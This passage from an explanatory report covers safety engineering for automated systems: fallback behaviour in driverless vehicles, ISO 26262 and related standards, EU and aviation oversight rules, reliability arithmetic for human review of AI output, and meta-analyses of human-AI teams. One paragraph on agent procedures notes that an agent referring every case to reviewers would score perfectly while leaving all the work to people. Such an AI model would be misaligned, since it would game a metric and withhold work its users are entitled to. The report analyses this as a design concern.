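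When a trip cannot or should not continue, the fallback has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) uses J3016's definition of this as a condition that reduces the risk of a crash at that point. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised the term as ambiguous.

In Becker and colleagues' study, the term covers quite different options. The car might steer itself to the roadside if two of three redundant elements fail, or stop in its lane with its hazard lights on if all three fail. Becker and colleagues accept that stopping in a lane may otherwise be unsafe, but they prefer it to letting a faulty system carry on at full speed.

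SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a comment on a draft UN regulation, points out that the draft did not require manufacturers to report when a car reached a "mitigated risk condition" in an unsafe place. A company's records could therefore show that its cars completed every stop, even if some of them stopped in fast traffic.

### Switching off and carrying on

An automated driving system can disengage as soon as it detects a fault if the driver is attentive. Becker and colleagues list immediate disengagement as a safe state only for Level 1 (help with steering or speed alone) and for Level 2 with an engaged driver. At Level 3, the system has to keep driving while the person gets ready to take over. A Level 4 vehicle may have no steering wheel, in which case a person can't take over.

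This changes how many copies of a component the car needs. A *fail-safe* design might have two controllers that check each other. If they disagree, the car cannot determine which is wrong, so it goes to a safe state. A *fail-operational* design might have three controllers that vote. If one disagrees with the other two, the car ignores it and keeps steering. The steering motors and power supply need similar backups, because three working controllers cannot steer the car if its only steering motor has failed.

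Becker and colleagues consider redundancy with identical parts generally suitable for Level 4. They ask for more analysis at that level when the redundant parts differ, such as cameras combined with laser sensors, because software that compares unlike data is more complex. But identical parts are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. For example, three identical cameras protect the car if one breaks, but low sun can blind all three at once.

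Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a way to score the car's own fallback in place of the missing driver. They call it transferability: the ability to hand control from the main driving software to a backup and reach a minimal risk condition in time, without creating a new hazard. It has four classes, from T0 (the best) to T3. An engineer compares the class that tests support in particular conditions with the class that the design promises:

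ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

For example, a manufacturer might claim that its truck can reliably stop on the hard shoulder, which is T1. Tests might show that where the shoulder is blocked, the truck can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The gap is 1, and the manufacturer has to test further, qualify its claim or keep the truck off such roads. A gap of 2 or more means the evidence does not support the claim in those conditions.

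Shinde and colleagues base the class on the lower confidence bound of the success rate and want manufacturers to publish the sample size with it. This rule is demanding because ten successful stops in ten tests show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 74%. The proposal is not part of ISO 26262, and they do not set pass marks because these should depend on the vehicle and the road. Several of them, including Shinde, work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

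Safety requirements for driverless vehicles also cover how predictable the vehicle is to people outside it. Pedestrians have no driver to make eye contact with, so they rely mainly on how the vehicle moves. A driverless truck that brakes erratically may confuse a cyclist beside it even if it obeys every traffic law.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", as when a camera system works as its engineers intended but still fails to recognise a pedestrian. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was a failure of this kind.

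ISO 21448 also calls for engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a Level 2 car, this includes a driver trusting the system too much. A Level 4 car avoids this misuse because it has no driver, but that also means nobody is there to notice a pedestrian its cameras miss.

A third standard, UL 4600, specifies what the manufacturer's evidence must cover but does not prescribe a design. The manufacturer writes a *safety case*, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For an autonomous vehicle, the argument must cover the fallback, among many other topics.

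Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must provide a safety case, maintain an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, and monitor and report its performance on the road, according to UN News (2026). The rules remove the driver but add duties for people at the manufacturer, so they write into law Dietterich's claim that the organisation is part of the AI system.

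### Numerical targets

Some standards set numerical limits on how often a system may fail. For large aircraft, certification guidance in both Europe and the United States sets stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must have an average probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, and no single fault may cause it. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" failure, one class down, and 10⁻⁵ for a "major" one.

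Under the guidance, a failure's class depends partly on how much it raises the crew's workload and whether the crew can still cope. If pilots can handle the loss of an automatic function with some extra effort, the failure may be only major. If nobody is on board and the aircraft would crash, the same failure is catastrophic, and its permitted probability is 10,000 times lower.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics in industry, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a SIL concerns only the probability of failure, while an ASIL also reflects severity, exposure and controllability. However, when engineers decide which SIL a function needs, one of IEC 61508's methods has them consider whether people could avoid the danger.

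| SIL | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Removing a person can move a function from the middle column to the right-hand column. For example, software might shut down a chemical reactor if the operator overlooks a dangerous pressure, which might happen once in several years. If the plant removes the operator and the software controls the pressure itself, a software failure can directly cause dangerous pressure at any time.

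ISO 26262 also suggests hourly limits for dangerous random hardware failures, 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL B and 10⁻⁸ at ASIL D. In the lane-centring example, removing the driver therefore makes the hardware target ten times stricter.

These hardware targets cover random failures, such as a worn contact or a broken chip. For software errors, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 mostly prescribe how developers specify, write and test the program. Neither table gives an acceptable error rate for a neural network that interprets a scene. A company could meet the ASIL D hardware target with a computer that reliably runs a poor vision model, so it also needs ISO 21448. It is also very hard to demonstrate that a system meets a target as low as 10⁻⁹.

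### Human authority in aviation and EU law

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority stays with people. Level 1 is assistance, in which the AI helps a pilot or controller take in information (1A) or choose what to do (1B). Level 2 is human-AI teaming. In cooperation (2A), the AI helps people reach their own goal under their direction. In collaboration (2B), the two work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes, so each needs to know what the other understands. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which a person can still step in (3A) or nobody supervises (3B).

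EASA's level numbers do not match SAE's. An EASA Level 2 system is a teammate in the National Academies' sense, while an SAE Level 2 car may only steer and keep its distance from the car ahead. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers only EASA Levels 1 and 2. For these levels, EASA asks developers to show that people can understand the AI's output and keep a suitable role. At Level 2B, EASA also expects the AI and the person to share situation awareness, a requirement that does not apply to an AI working alone.

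Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, setting and autonomy.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so an AI that acts alone can comply if people can supervise and stop it. The exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act lets EU or national law waive this requirement for police and border control where it would be disproportionate. The South Wales police's false alarms show why such a check might be useful, but a waiver could remove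 it for police.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The new date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, it is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the duties were delayed partly so that technical standards could be ready first.

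Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. They remain under their own safety laws, and under the Act, EU lawmakers are to take its requirements into account when they add rules to those laws. Driverless taxis in Europe therefore fall mainly under vehicle regulation.

### STPA on a lane-centring system

A risk rating starts from a list of hazards, which analysts can draw up with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed. STPA looks for hazards in control actions and feedback as well as in broken parts. The analyst first names the loss to prevent, here a crash, and then draws who or what controls the system, what each controller can do and what information it gets back. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe because it is missing, comes at the wrong moment, or is too strong, too weak, too long or too short.

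Becker and colleagues ran STPA on their lane-centring system, which has two controllers, the driver and a control module. The module can command a change of position in the lane, engage the system or disengage it. The driver can switch the system on, switch it off or resume steering. The module gets feedback from lane sensors and from sensors that check whether the driver is paying attention. The driver watches the road and may get signals from a display, a chime or a vibrating wheel.

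The analysis found 48 unsafe control actions, 27 by the module and 21 by the driver. One comes from a safety feature. At the lower levels, the module disengages when it detects that the driver is not paying attention, because it should not steer unsupervised. But then nobody may be steering. A check for broken parts could miss this, because the sensor and the module both work as designed.

Becker and colleagues compared STPA with an older method, the hazard and operability study, in which analysts consider what would happen if each function of a system failed in various ways. The older method identified five hazards, and STPA identified six. The extra one was that neither the driver nor the car is controlling the steering. The analysts then merged it into a broader hazard, a badly coordinated transfer of control, which the older method had also identified. STPA's advantage in this study was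 therefore modest, though it did describe the gap in control explicitly.

The driver remains in the analysis at every level. Becker and colleagues caution that in a car without a human operator, some of the driver's requirements may pass to a supervisory controller, which is higher-level software that would need its own analysis. In the table below, the left-hand column comes from their study, and the right-hand column is a sketch of where an analyst might begin for a Level 4 car.

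| | Driver supervises | No driver |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Driver and control module | Trip-planning software, control module and perhaps remote staff |
| Control actions | Driver switches the system on or off and resumes steering; module steers, engages and disengages | Planner starts or suspends lane centring and orders a stop; module steers; remote staff advise |
| Feedback | Road, display, chimes and vibration for the driver; lane position and driver's attention for the module | Lane position and fault reports for the software; video and status data for remote staff |
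| An unsafe control action | Module disengages while the driver is not paying attention | Planner suspends lane centring before another function has taken over the steering |
| A hazard found only here | Driver and system each assume that the other is steering | Car stops in a dangerous place and nobody on board can move it |

Removing the driver eliminates 21 of the 48 unsafe control actions but does not make the system 44% safer. Some of the driver's decisions pass to the planner, which can also mistime them. If remote staff can send the car instructions, handover problems may return, with the added delay of a mobile network. The counts also depend on how finely the analysts divide up the system. They help analysts check that no case has been skipped, but they don't measure how often each case occurs.

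### Failures between a person and an AI

STPA treats both the driver and the module as controllers. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) presents a method that focuses on the interactions between them. The method is intended for use early in design, when changes are still easy to make.

The analyst starts with a diagram that shows the person's and the AI's activities side by side, as two cycles of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. The analyst then marks every point where one passes something to the other. At each point, the analyst goes through a general list of possible failures and rewrites the relevant ones for the specific system. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

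The general list has two parts. The first covers whether people use the AI's output as its designers intended, or misuse, abuse or ignore it. The second covers whether the output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether it changes when the same input is repeated or slightly altered, whether it conveys uncertainty, and whether it gets worse gradually or suddenly near the limits of what the system can handle.

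Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A real incident inspired the example. In December 2023, an aircraft declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner.

Suppose that the AI's recommendation makes no sense to the controller. Tracing back to the causes, the analyst might find that the situation was at the edge of what the designers had planned for, or that small changes in the data kept reordering the sequence. Tracing forward to the consequences, the analyst might find that the controller learns to ignore the AI, or follows its advice without understanding it. Training controllers to trust the AI more would reduce the first error but encourage the second. Changing the AI so that it revises a recommendation only after a substantial change in the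 data would reduce both.

The example shows how the method works but does not test whether it finds failures that STPA would miss. Larwood and colleagues present the method as a supplement to established safety analysis. It applies most obviously to teams, but an AI that acts alone also exchanges information with the people who configure it, answer its alerts and audit its results.

### Requirements for AI agents

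AI agents work with files and websites, where "stop at the roadside" has no direct equivalent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest giving each agent a written operating procedure like one for a junior operator. It would list the tools the agent may use, the actions it must never take, and the points where it must stop or get a person's confirmation. Since an agent might not follow instructions, the organisation also has to enforce the procedure through limited permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive.

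Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an AI recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. This rewards caution, but referrals need a limit, because an agent that referred every case would score perfectly and leave all the work to its reviewers. Pan and colleagues also hold that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested. After a change to the model, the instructions or the tools, the organisation has to retest whatever the change affects. Such changes may happen far more often than a carmaker redesigns a steering motor.

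In the table below, "relaxed" and "tightened" compare each arrangement with the other, and "new" marks a requirement that the other arrangement largely lacks.

| Requirement | A person supervises or stands ready | The AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the automation | Relaxed if an attentive person can correct the fault in time | Tightened, from ASIL B to D for sudden loss of lane centring |
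| Response to a first fault | Relaxed: the system may switch off if the person is ready | Tightened: the system must keep working until it reaches a safe state |
| Minimal risk condition | Relaxed: the person may bring the vehicle there | Tightened: the system must get there itself, on every kind of road it uses |
| Checks on the person's attention | New | None during the task |
| Transfer of control to a person | New: clear warning, enough time and no doubt about who is in control | Relaxed, unless remote staff or passengers can take over |
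| Output that people can understand | Tightened: they need to understand it before they act | Relaxed during the task, but auditors and repair staff still need it |
| Noticing unsuitable conditions | Relaxed: the person may notice what the system misses | Tightened: the system must recognise its own limits |
| Behaviour that bystanders can predict | Relaxed: a driver can also signal or make eye contact | Tightened: bystanders depend mainly on how the vehicle moves |
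| An AI agent's permissions | Relaxed where a person confirms risky actions | Tightened: limits that the agent cannot waive |

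## Calculating what a human check adds to reliability

ISO 26262 gives a driver credit for correcting faults, but only on a coarse scale from C0 to C3. Probability theory allows a finer estimate. Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of cases, and a reviewer judging the same cases unaided would be wrong on 10%. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Shared mistakes

The two error rates can be multiplied only if the errors are independent. This means that the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong on a case that the AI got wrong than on any other. The AI and the reviewer would then both be wrong on 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%, of cases, and the check would catch nine in ten of the AI's errors. In practice, some cases are hard for both. For example, the software and the radiologist may both miss a faint cancer in dense breast tissue.

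Error correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 when the errors are independent and rises as more of them coincide. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use this formula:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ is the AI's error rate, e₂ is the reviewer's, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, the square root is √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.042. With a correlation of 0.3, the AI and the reviewer are both wrong in 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.042 = 0.0146, or 1.46%, of cases. In 10,000 cases the AI makes 200 errors, and the reviewer misses 146 of them, compared with 20 if their errors were independent.

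A correlation of 0.3 is high for two error rates this far apart. The AI and the reviewer can't both be wrong more often than the AI is wrong, so the correlation can't exceed about 0.43, which it reaches when the reviewer misses every one of the AI's errors.

Automation bias raises the correlation between the human's errors and the AI's. A clinic could therefore weaken its check just by showing radiologists the AI's answer before they look at the images.

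### Correct answers overturned

Even the 1.46% is optimistic, because it holds only if the right answer is chosen every time the AI and the reviewer disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 11.6% of cases, and the AI is right in most of those. If the reviewer's answer were always used, the final error rate would be 10%, five times the AI's.

Real reviewers override more selectively. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct outputs. Missed errors make up 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8% of all cases, and false overrides make up 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.96%. The total error rate is 2.76%, which is higher than the AI's 2% without the check.

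Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Correct outputs are 49 times as common as errors here, so the check reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. In the table, the reviewer stays the same and only the AI changes.

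| AI's error rate | Error rate after review | Break-even rate of false overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 2.76% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 2.19% | 0.3% |

The same reviewer nearly halves errors when the AI is poor but more than quadruples them when it is good. An organisation that judged its human check worthwhile may therefore need to measure it again after upgrading the AI.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the AI's errors are missed cancers and the false overrides are unneeded recalls, the reviewer in the example prevents 120 missed cancers per 10,000 cases but causes 196 unneeded recalls. The review does more good than harm if a missed cancer is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as an unneeded recall, and it is plausibly far more harmful. An organisation can also send overridden cases to another radiologist instead of treating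 the override as final, so that most false overrides only take up extra time.

### When a combination can beat its better member

If accuracy is the only goal, a human-AI team is worth having only if it is more accurate than its better member working alone. Guo and colleagues studied when this is possible. They considered any rule that combines the two members' answers and confidence levels into one decision, such as choosing the more confident member's answer. They did not cover discussions in which people and AI reach an answer that neither started with.

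Part of their proof applies at any level of accuracy. To beat the better member alone, the rule has to settle disagreements correctly more often than it would by always siding with that member. In the running example with independent errors, the AI is right in 84% of disagreements, so a rule that picks the right side 80% of the time would do worse than ignoring the reviewer. With a correlation of 0.3, the AI is right in 94% of disagreements. Correlation therefore leaves the reviewer fewer errors to correct and makes those errors harder to pick out.

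Their headline result, which is simpler but much less general, is a critical correlation above which no such rule can beat the better member. For two equally accurate members who do little better than guessing, it roughly equals their accuracy, or about 0.5. The paper's plain-English explanation extends this to members who are right 80% of the time and puts their limit at 0.8. But the paper's formula then gives 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near chance accuracy. Few organisations would deploy an AI that is barely better than guessing, so the simple threshold is no guide to whether a particular check is worth having.

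The paper also tests the theory on data from people and AI models labelling images. Pairs below the critical correlation gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which could be chance. With 16 possible labels, gains stopped at a correlation of only about 0.2. These results support the general idea that shared errors limit a team. However, the paper reports 4,000 pairs, although 145 participants and 20 models can form only 2,900 human-AI pairs.

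Two other theoretical papers reach similar conclusions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who count the same evidence twice because they treat the AI's advice as new evidence even when it rests on information they already have. In this model, a team can beat both members only while the AI is strong enough to help but too weak to replace the person. That range narrows as their information overlaps more, and it disappears with enough overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between human and AI errors and reports that current models do not meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different mistakes from people helped little.

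### Estimating how often people err

Nuclear engineers have needed numbers like the reviewer's 10% for decades, and they get them from human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people make mistakes. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US nuclear regulator, describes one of the most widely used, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst splits a job into steps and gives each step a basic error probability, taken from data where they exist and from expert judgement where they don't, then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, experience and the quality of the instructions.

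The last adjustment is for dependence, the same problem that correlation measures. Swain and Guttmann call it "most unusual" for one person's check to be fully independent of another's work. They expect more dependence between people with similar training, status and responsibilities. THERP has five levels of dependence, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single equation covers them all:

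P(reviewer misses an error) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the reviewer's basic error rate and a is the degree of dependence, which THERP sets at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. Applied to the AI that errs on 2% of cases and the reviewer who errs on 10%, this gives:

| Dependence | Reviewer misses | Errors left, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% of AI errors | 0.20% |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.29% |
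| Moderate | 22.9% | 0.46% |
| High | 55% | 1.10% |
| Complete | 100% | 2.00% |

The correlation of 0.3 used earlier means that the reviewer misses 73% of the AI's errors, which falls between high and complete dependence.

The choice of dependence level affects the result of this calculation more than anything else, but the values assigned to the levels are poorly supported. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a basis for the five values, that the handbook itself recommended revising them, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. They made a first attempt to estimate dependence from data, using student operators who started up a simulated nuclear plant. Across eight pairs of actions, dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" value of 14%. But each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed. The list also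 leaves out pairs that never failed together, so it could not have shown zero dependence.

The handbook's error rates are also only a rough guide for AI supervision, because they have wide margins even for the trained plant staff it describes. For an error rate above 1%, its general guideline is to divide by five for the lower bound and multiply by two to five for the upper. A 10% miss rate could then be anything from 2% to 50%, which would leave errors in 0.04% to 1% of cases after review, before any allowance for dependence. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

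The chance of human error also depends on the kind of work. Boring and Blackman describe a later and simpler method, SPAR-H, which starts from a standard error rate and multiplies it by factors for eight conditions. According to the reference page *SPAR-H*, the standard rate is 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure but 1 in 100 for working out what is happening, which is most of what someone checking an AI does.

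A single miss rate also leaves out the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described. Swain and Guttmann assume that operators are most likely to notice an abnormal display when they first look over the control room, and that the chance of noticing one then falls quickly.

An analyst may be unable to look up a basic error rate for a person reviewing AI output, because the chance of missing an error depends on how convincing the AI's wrong answer is. A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) seems better suited to this. The analyst works out how a first failure changes the conditions for the next action, such as the time left, and recalculates that action's error rate. When a person reviews AI output, those conditions would include a plausible wrong answer already on the screen. The analyst would need to redo the estimate whenever an update changed the kinds of mistake the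 AI makes.

### Errors over many steps

So far each case has been a single decision. An AI agent may take a hundred steps to finish a job, and one wrong step can spoil it. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the probability of at least one failure in n steps, each with failure probability p, as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such jobs without a mistake, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps. These figures apply if every step is equally risky and the agent never repairs its own mistakes. An agent that repairs some of them will do better than 37%.

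A checkpoint lets someone catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Suppose the checker catches 90% of faulty work and never rejects good work, and the agent gets one more try at any rejected work.

| Checking | Jobs that end correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One check, after step 100 | 57% |
| A check after every 10 steps | 84% |
| A check after every 10 steps that catches only 60% of faulty work | 64% |

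Frequent checks work better because the agent redoes only ten steps, which it gets right 90% of the time, instead of the whole job. In this example, ten mediocre checks beat one good check, though they take more of the checker's time.

These figures assume that the new attempt has an independent chance of success. An agent that has misunderstood the task may repeat the same mistake, in which case more checking won't raise the success rate above 37%. A final check is still useful because it catches most of the failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. The checker stops 57% of all jobs, and only 6% go out wrong. Neither a retry nor a final check helps if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file, so a check on an irreversible step has to come before that step.

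People sometimes notice a mistake as they carry on with the work. Swain and Guttmann analyse a technician who sets up test equipment and then uses it to calibrate three instruments in a row. They put the chance of a faulty set-up at 1%, and a faulty set-up would make all three calibrations wrong. If the fault is large, the first instrument needs a big adjustment, which will probably make the technician suspicious. If it is small, the first adjustment seems routine, but needing a second in a row makes the technician suspicious nine times in ten. They assume that half of the faults are small. On their figures, the technician miscalibrates all three instruments about once in 2,000 jobs, and small faults account for 99% of those failures. Someone checking AI work can likewise expect that most of the errors they miss will be ones that looked ordinary.

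### Demonstrating a rare failure rate

An organisation that calculates a low failure rate still has to show that the system achieves it. The easiest case to calculate is a test with no failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials for this probability to fall to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p. This is the "rule of three", and it means that a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

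Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show how safe they are. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Any death would raise the number of miles needed. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles if their true death rate is 20% lower.

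Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply about the study, adds that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A later post to the same list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage, although nobody would develop one without extensive precautions. Its writer would count this prior evidence, but accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how much confidence it justifies.

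Aircraft software has far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce a failure.

Engineers have tried to get around this by combining several less reliable programs. If three separately written versions each fail once in a million runs and their errors are independent, a majority vote would be wrong only about three times in a trillion. Testers can measure the one-in-a-million rate, but they also have to show that the errors are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so independent versions would fail together at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher,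 testers could run the system for a century and probably never see the versions fail together.

There is good reason to doubt that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. AI models also share errors. The same objection applies to a human check, so a company can't establish that its AI and reviewer fail together only once in ten million cases by measuring their failure rates separately and multiplying them.

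Testing a team directly is harder than testing software. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails on no more than 1 case in 100,000 takes 300,000 cases without a failure. Software that needs a tenth of a second per case can run them in about eight hours, if someone has already collected the cases and knows the right answers. A reviewer who spends a minute on each would need 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work, and the result would describe only that reviewer, whereas the software's result would apply to every exact copy.

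People also change during the test as they learn and get tired, and they may concentrate harder when they know that someone is assessing them. Butler and Finelli note that establishing a failure rate takes even more testing when the rate varies over time.

A more practical approach is to test the reviewer on outputs that the AI is known to have got wrong. With 200 such errors mixed into ordinary work, an organisation could estimate a catch rate of around 60% to within about seven percentage points. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the share of errors the reviewer misses then gives the rate at which errors get through. Because the test uses the AI's actual mistakes, this calculation does not assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The same test also shows how often the reviewer overturns correct outputs. But if the organisation adds so many errors that reviewers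 start to expect them, it will overestimate how many they would catch in normal work. And if the AI errs very rarely, there may not be 200 real mistakes to use.

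## Experiments on people working with AI and supervising it

Hundreds of experiments have compared people who use AI with people who don't. Far fewer have also tested the AI alone, which an organisation needs to know about when deciding whether to keep a person in a task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled the results of both kinds of experiment in October 2026. On average, people did better with generative AI than without it, but person and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

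### Teams compared with people and AI alone

AI agents did most of the pooling. A paper qualified if it was in English, had passed peer review and measured how well people did a task both alone and with generative AI. The researchers began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The agents followed citations to and from every qualifying paper, which produced 15,495 records. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, running on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results. The agents repeat the search on a schedule, so the estimates change as new papers appear.

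An agent built on a different company's model, Claude Fable 5.1, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes. By the rule of three, finding no such errors in 30 papers is still consistent with errors in up to about 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues add that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

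The experiments measured accuracy, speed, quality and much else, so the analysis converts each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's mean score − comparison's mean score) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the mean, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. The pooled result for teams against people alone was g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which would put the average team at about 75 points, ahead of roughly 70% of the people working alone. The result for teams against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, was g = −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), or 3.5 points behind.

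Both results can be true at once. In the invented example from the calculations above, the reviewer and the AI together made far fewer errors than the reviewer alone but slightly more than the AI alone. A company that measured only how much its staff improved would consider the pairing a success.

The unfavourable result rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, include a test of the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20. Part of the shortfall may also come from the method. If a person and an AI are about equally good, using whichever happened to score higher as the benchmark makes it slightly too hard to beat. The favourable result has a different weakness. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes.

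The same team's 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI such as classifiers. It found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). The new analysis uses almost entirely different studies, so it is good evidence that this pattern did not depend on the older technology. It provides little evidence that teams have got worse, because −0.23 is well inside the new confidence interval.

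Results vary widely in both analyses. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that 97.7% of the variation in the 2024 data reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The figure for the new data is about 93%. An average over such different tasks therefore poorly predicts the result in any one hospital or control room.

### When a team beats both members

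The 2024 analysis found that relative ability mattered most. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding as follows. Teams typically outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can tell which suggestions to reject, while people who are worse than the AI often can't, so their corrections include many mistakes. Working together also tended to improve performance on tasks that involved creating something and worsen it on decisions.

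In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance most where the AI alone was stronger than they were, mainly in decision tasks. Together, the two analyses suggest that an AI assistant may look most valuable, compared with unaided staff, on tasks where the AI would do better without them.

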